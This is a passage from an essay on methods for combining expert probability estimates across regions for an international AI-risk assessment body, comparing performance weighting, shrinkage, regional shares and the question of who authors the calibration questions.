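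Suppose a safeguard would prevent the harm and costs a fifth as much as the harm would. An official who compares expected costs should buy it if the probability of harm is above 20%. The official would buy it under four of the six rules, but not under performance weighting or the even mix.

Mixed designs are for questions with one answer for everyone, so before choosing a rule, the organisers should check that both regions are answering the same question. If region B's experts are thinking of harm in their own countries, 12% and 40% could both be right. The body should then publish both, as the WHO did with its separate estimates for each subregion.

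### Recruiting evenly, then scoring

The simplest mixed design recruits a balanced panel and then weights the judges by their scores. This needn't reduce accuracy, because every region has a chance to supply the best judges and newcomers may make different mistakes from the other judges. The design is also easy to explain. But it guarantees each region seats without ensuring that they carry any influence, and in the invented panel region B gets a tenth of the weight.

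Recruiting more people in a region only slowly raises the chance of finding a well-calibrated expert. In the WHO's 2026 study, about 11% of experts had calibration scores above 0.05. At that rate, organisers would need to recruit 20 people in a region to have a 90% chance of finding at least one such expert. Few regions could supply 20 specialists on a single AI risk.

The country a panel member represents may also be a poor guide to their background. Corbera's *Who writes international climate change reports?* found that more contributors to the IPCC's fifth assessment of how to limit climate change had trained in the United States and the United Kingdom than in any other countries, although they formally represented a wider range. Such contributors may still help a government accept the report. CIPS's *Whose Views?* argues that the legitimacy of IPCC reports depends partly on countries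 feeling that "their" scientists took part. An organiser who wants panel members to make different errors, as well as represent different countries, should record where candidates trained and worked.

The people who draw up the list of candidates have the most opportunity to manipulate this design. They can't control the scores, but they can invite only experts whose views they already know.

### Scoring experts within their own region

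Dividing the weight between regions first, and using scores only within each region, guarantees every region its share. It can also give one person a great deal of influence. The region B expert who said 30% gets half of the weight here, compared with a tenth under ordinary performance weighting. If that expert had said 90%, the estimate would have risen by 30 points, from 20.8% to 50.8%, compared with only 6 points under ordinary performance weighting.

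The accuracy of the result depends on the best expert in the weakest region. If nobody from region B had passed the test, the analysts would have needed another rule for that half of the estimate, such as equal weights, which would give 25.8% overall. Small panels also make the scores less useful, as the WHO found when performance weighting helped little in several of its poorest subregions.

This design is fairly transparent if the body publishes the regional shares and the weights within each region. A reader who sees only that "both regions count equally" would not guess that three people produced the estimate and five others had no effect on it.

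### Minimum weights and shrinkage

Analysts can also limit how much the scores affect the weights. If they give everyone on the panel 5% of the weight, 40% in total, and divide the other 60% according to the scores, the estimate is 17.1%. This gives the same weights as mixing 40% equal weighting with 60% performance weighting, which statisticians call shrinkage because it shrinks the differences between the weights.

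*A Bayesian Framework for Combining Valuation Estimates* (2007) describes a version of this idea that Clemen and Winkler proposed in 1986. Their formula pulls weights towards equality, but strong evidence can still make them unequal. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) describes a mix of equal weights and estimated optimal weights, in which the data determine the share of each.

Shrinking weights toward equality works because half a correction brings more than half the benefit. In the earlier example of two experts with error variances of V and 2V, equal weights gave a combined variance of 0.75V. The best weights lowered it to 0.67V if analysts identified the better expert, but raised it to 1.00V if they picked the wrong one. Weights halfway between the best and equal weights, 7/12 and 5/12, give 0.69V when the analysts are right and 0.85V when they are wrong. This keeps three-quarters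 of the gain with about two-fifths of the loss. To break even with equal weights, analysts need to pick the better expert 62.5% of the time instead of 75%.

With only four calibration questions, the full weights do not beat equal weighting, but the halfway weights still reduce the variance by 2.6%. With ten questions, the full and halfway weights each reduce it by around 5%. An AI body is unlikely to have many good calibration questions, so it has more reason than most to shrink its weights toward equal weighting.

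Simulations by Calleo also support this. On 40 new questions, performance weights with the usual optimised cut-off performed between 1% worse and 6% better than equal weights. Without a cut-off, they performed 13% to 19% better. Some of the simulated experts were much worse than others by design, which favours any method that uses scores. Dropping the cut-off also removes Cooke's guarantee that honest answers score best in the long run. A mix of performance and equal weights keeps this guarantee if analysts apply the cut-off to the performance part and add the equal part afterwards.

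Selecting experts by their records and then weighting them equally also limits the influence of one high scorer. For forecasts of eurozone inflation and interest rates, *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* (2020) tries every group of up to four from 19 forecasters, 5,035 groups in all, and uses the group with the best record so far. In the invented panel, averaging the three experts who passed the test gives 18.3%.

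Some newer methods would be a poor choice for a panel with a regional minority. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (Su, Guo and Zhang, 2026) weights experts by their past records and by how close their current answers are to the consensus. This method beat the alternatives it was tested against on forecasts of Walmart's sales and the American economy. Without any past records, it would give 74% of the weight in the invented panel to the expert who said 20%, because that answer is closest to the average, and less than 1% to the one who said 50%. The method includes past records partly because an outlying forecaster may know something the others don't. If those records were short, though, region B's experts would lose influence simply by disagreeing.

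Their method pulls the weights towards a starting set that the organisers can choose, so an international body could start from something other than equal weights. On the invented panel, mixing performance weights evenly with equal regional weights gives 19.8%, and mixing them evenly with population weights gives 24%.

Deciding how much to shrink is hard. Economists with decades of quarterly forecasts can estimate the best share, but *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, describes weights as especially hard to optimise for probability forecasts with short histories. The Survey of Professional Forecasters in the United States still publishes equal-weighted probabilities. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) describes equal performance among forecasters as a plausible default assumption under such uncertainty.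 An AI body would have to choose the share by judgment and announce it before anyone sees the answers, so that the organisers could not adjust it to get the estimate they prefer. In the invented panel, moving ten points of weight from performance weighting to equal weighting adds 0.9 points to the estimate.

Experts who fail the test also keep some influence under shrinkage. If the region B expert who said 40% claimed 90% to draw attention to the harm, the even mix would rise by 3 points. The equal-weighted estimate would rise by 6 points, and the performance-weighted estimate would not change.

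### Publishing several aggregates

A body can publish the results of several weighting rules instead of choosing one. This loses no accuracy and shows readers how much the result depends on the weights. The risk is that a government will quote whichever figure supports its position, such as 34.4% if it wants to act or 13.5% if it doesn't.

The body can reduce that risk by stating in advance what each number is for. It might name the shrunken performance estimate as the one to use in cost-benefit calculations, and publish the regional averages of 12% and 40% to show where experts disagree. Analysts can also score every aggregate, including an equal-regions pool, just as they score an individual expert, because any set of weights produces a pooled answer to each calibration question.

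Cooke and Goossens write that there is no scientific objection to using the equal-weighted pool as long as it is acceptably calibrated. In their view, the analyst's job is to identify the best combination and say which others are acceptable. In 38 of their 45 panels, the equal-weighted pool had a calibration score above 0.05. A body could therefore agree on its regional shares first, test the calibration of the resulting pool, and switch to a different rule only if the pool fails. With ten questions the test is easy to pass, so it would catch serious failures but miss moderate ones.

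Publishing more detail can also reveal who gave which answer. In a region with three experts, a government that sees the regional answers may guess who said 50%. Cooke and Goossens publish experts' names and answers without linking them, but this protects people less as the groups get smaller.

### What Cooke's conditions rule out

Cooke sets four conditions for what he calls rational consensus, and some of these designs meet them better than others. Scrutability means that reviewers can see the data and reproduce the result. Empirical control means that analysts check the experts' numbers against measurements. Neutrality means that the method encourages experts to say what they believe. Fairness means that analysts don't judge the experts before processing their answers.

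Fixed regional shares violate the fairness condition. In the equal-regions pool, each expert from region B has 17% of the weight and each from region A has 10%, before anyone has answered a question. Scoring within regions has the same defect, because region A's five experts split the same total weight as region B's three. Shrinking towards equal weights meets the condition, since every expert starts in the same position.

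Cooke's rule applies only once a panel exists. By then, someone has always judged the experts, usually from their CVs, as the WHO did with a points system. A body can therefore seek regional balance through recruitment without breaking the rule, which is the main argument for balancing at that stage rather than by adjusting the experts' weights.

Political consensus is the separate aim of giving interest groups equal shares. Cooke and Goossens's example is a series of studies of nuclear accidents by the European Union and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It is one of the few cases that show how poor calibration can be when groups get equal shares. In three of the seven panels, the equal-weighted pool had a calibration score of 0.001 or less. Performance weights raised two of these scores to 0.25 and 0.52, although on the same questions that set the weights. For the rate at which radioactive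 particles settle on the ground, 13 of the 14 measured values were above the pooled median. The performance-weighted pool did better, but it consisted of a single expert. None of the other 38 panels in the collection had an equal-weighted pool that scored 0.001 or less, although four scored 0.05 or less. Seven panels can't show that balancing interests caused the difference, but they show that a balanced panel can be badly wrong.

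Cooke and Goossens's standard answer to clients who worry about giving an expert zero weight is that other experts have already contributed that person's knowledge, so including it would only add noise. This may often be true of engineers who have worked on the same kind of pipe. But it is untrue of the invented panel, where two of the three experts from region B get no weight and no expert with any weight gives an answer above 30%.

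An international body could most easily adopt Cooke's practice of agreeing on the method before anyone knows the result. A region that doesn't know how its experts will score has less reason to object to scoring. Under Cooke's rules, a party that withdraws only because the result hurts its interests isn't dissenting rationally, so the consensus stands. That settles the matter for scientists, but a UN assessment fails if half the member states withdraw, and Cooke's conditions don't cover that kind of failure.

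### Would governments use an estimate they had no part in?

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) examines why some scientific advice changes decisions and other advice doesn't. Cash and colleagues argue that advice has to reach a minimum level of salience, credibility and legitimacy, and that more of one can't make up for too little of another. Salience is how relevant the information is to the user's choices. Credibility is whether the user finds it scientifically sound. Legitimacy is whether the user thinks the process was fair and considered different people's values and concerns.

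Early in the IPCC's history, for instance, developing countries questioned its reports because few of their scientists had taken part. The governments that the Global Biodiversity Assessment was meant for had little interest in its questions and largely ignored it.

In southwest Nebraska, farmers and state officials chose questions for hydrologists to answer about a shrinking aquifer, such as what would happen if the state capped pumping or if farmers switched from corn to wheat. Federal and university scientists built the models, and local technicians measured the wells. Nobody averaged the farmers' guesses with the hydrologists' results. In several Texas districts without such links between scientists and local people, managers who wanted to limit pumping lacked information that could persuade residents.

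*Volcano alert level systems* reports that Cash and others later drew on more than 30 case studies. These provide a good deal of evidence that participation matters, but weaker evidence for weighting answers by region. Cash and colleagues say that developing countries may disregard a sound assessment if they believe nobody considered their views. A country could be satisfied that its views were considered if it helped set the questions, supplied data or saw its experts' reasons in print. The case studies also don't compare two equally accurate assessments that gave a region different weights. Cash and colleagues say that minimum levels exist but not where they are, so nobody can work out from their research how much accuracy to give up for legitimacy.

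They also warn that the aims can conflict, because users may suspect that politics has biased the science if governments are too closely involved. But including more developing-country scientists may make an assessment both more legitimate and more credible if they bring knowledge it lacked.

### Separating probabilities from values

The Nebraska example suggests having representatives of the regions and of affected people decide which harms to ask about and how bad each would be. Experts would estimate how likely the harms are, and their estimates would be weighted at least partly by calibration.

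Suppose the tested experts put the chance of an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a power grid at 13.5%, and the chance of a surge in AI-driven mobile-money fraud at 40%. Representatives of region A rate the severity of the two harms at 10 and 2 out of 10, and those of region B at 4 and 6. Multiplying probability by severity gives region A scores of 1.35 for the grid and 0.8 for fraud, and region B scores of 0.54 and 2.4. The regions have opposite priorities although they accept the same probabilities. Averaging their severity ratings with equal weight gives scores of 0.95 for the grid and 1.6 for fraud, so fraud comes first.

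If the body had also weighted the regions equally when estimating the probability of the grid attack, the estimate would have risen to 26% and the grid attack would have ranked first, with a score of 1.82. Region B's priority would then have ranked below it because Region B's experts had more influence over a probability. Publishing probabilities and severities in separate columns prevents this kind of accident and lets each government replace the severities with its own.

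This division of work has precedents. Oweke describes how governments help define the questions for the IPCC and its counterpart on biodiversity, while experts remain responsible for the evidence. According to Cash and colleagues, the US National Assessment of Climate Change brought regional groups together to set its agenda before experts began their analysis. In his interview with Nane and Hanea, Cooke similarly separates probabilities from preferences. Under the standard theory of rational choice, any coherent probabilities can be combined with any preferences. Cooke wants science to narrow down the probabilities, and calls preferences "another problem".

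Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues, in *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, list the confusion of values and facts among the serious faults of ordinary expert advice. Jasanoff (2020), in *Judgment Under Siege*, is more doubtful that this confusion can be removed from assessments. In her view, risk assessments for policy typically have no single outcome that everyone would accept as correct, and incoherence is normal in such fields. This is a fair description of a question such as "How dangerous is AI?", but it applies much less to whether a named type of attack will cause a stated loss by a stated date.

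Values affect the wording of such questions, though. The representatives should decide whether a catastrophe means a million deaths or a tenth of humanity before the experts give any numbers, because the probability depends heavily on the definition. Values also affect the choice between aggregates. An official who thinks a missed warning is much worse than a false alarm may reasonably prefer an estimate with wider ranges, even if it scores slightly worse.

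A bigger difficulty is that people in underrepresented regions have facts to contribute as well as values. *‘It's like these scientists own the rains’*, about disaster warnings in Malawi, describes the neglect of indigenous knowledge as part of a struggle over who gets to define risk. Asking Malawians only how bad a flood would be would repeat this neglect, since they may also know something about when floods come. Region B's experts may say 40% because they have seen safeguards that work in region A fail in their own. The discussion before the final estimates should bring out such reasons so that other experts can change their answers. If the reasons are good, the probability will rise without regional weights.

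The division also moves the opportunity for manipulation to the severity ratings. A government that can't influence the probabilities may exaggerate severity to attract funding, and no test can expose this because severity has no true value to check against. Anchoring the scale to something concrete, such as deaths or months of lost income, would make exaggeration easier to spot. It would also make ratings easier to compare across regions, since a 6 in one may not mean the same as a 6 in another.

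### Who writes the test questions?

If calibration determines how experts' probabilities are combined, the people who write the calibration questions have considerable influence over the result. Questions drawn from American benchmarks and European statistics will be more familiar to experts who work with those sources.

Experts who know little about the data can still be well calibrated by giving wide ranges, as with the WHO's questions about American infection rates. But this is less reassuring when the questions are related, because the quarter of perfectly calibrated experts who failed in Calleo's simulations were the uninformed ones. An uninformed expert gives similar wide ranges for ten related quantities, so one surprise can push all ten true values into the same bin, while an informed expert has already foreseen part of the movement. An outsider can therefore fail a test built from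 another region's statistics without having been overconfident.

Calleo's correction for related questions lowered that failure rate to about 9%, but it also made the score less able to detect badly calibrated experts. In panels where half the experts were badly calibrated, the corrected score detected 56% of them instead of 76%. More questions of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number carries no more information than about 15 independent ones.

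Changing the calibration questions would help more. Each region could write the same number of questions from its own data, and all the experts could answer the full set. Nane and colleagues tailored some of the WHO's questions to each region, though a shortage of local data limited this. Experts from every region could also review the topics beforehand and object to those that nobody on the panel could reason about. Cooke and Goossens had this problem in a study of space debris, where they asked how many tracked particles entered orbit in particular years. The experts assumed steady growth, but the numbers were close to random.

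The body can then check whether authorship matters by recalculating the weights without each region's questions in turn. Suppose dropping region A's questions changes the invented panel's performance weights from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The estimate rises from 13.5% to 21%, close to the 22.5% from equal weights. If the swing is that large, the organisers should give the scores only a small share of the weight, and they should agree beforehand on how large a swing would trigger this change. The questions available for AI are a weak guide to judgment about catastrophe, so the share may have to be small even if every region's questions give the same ranking.
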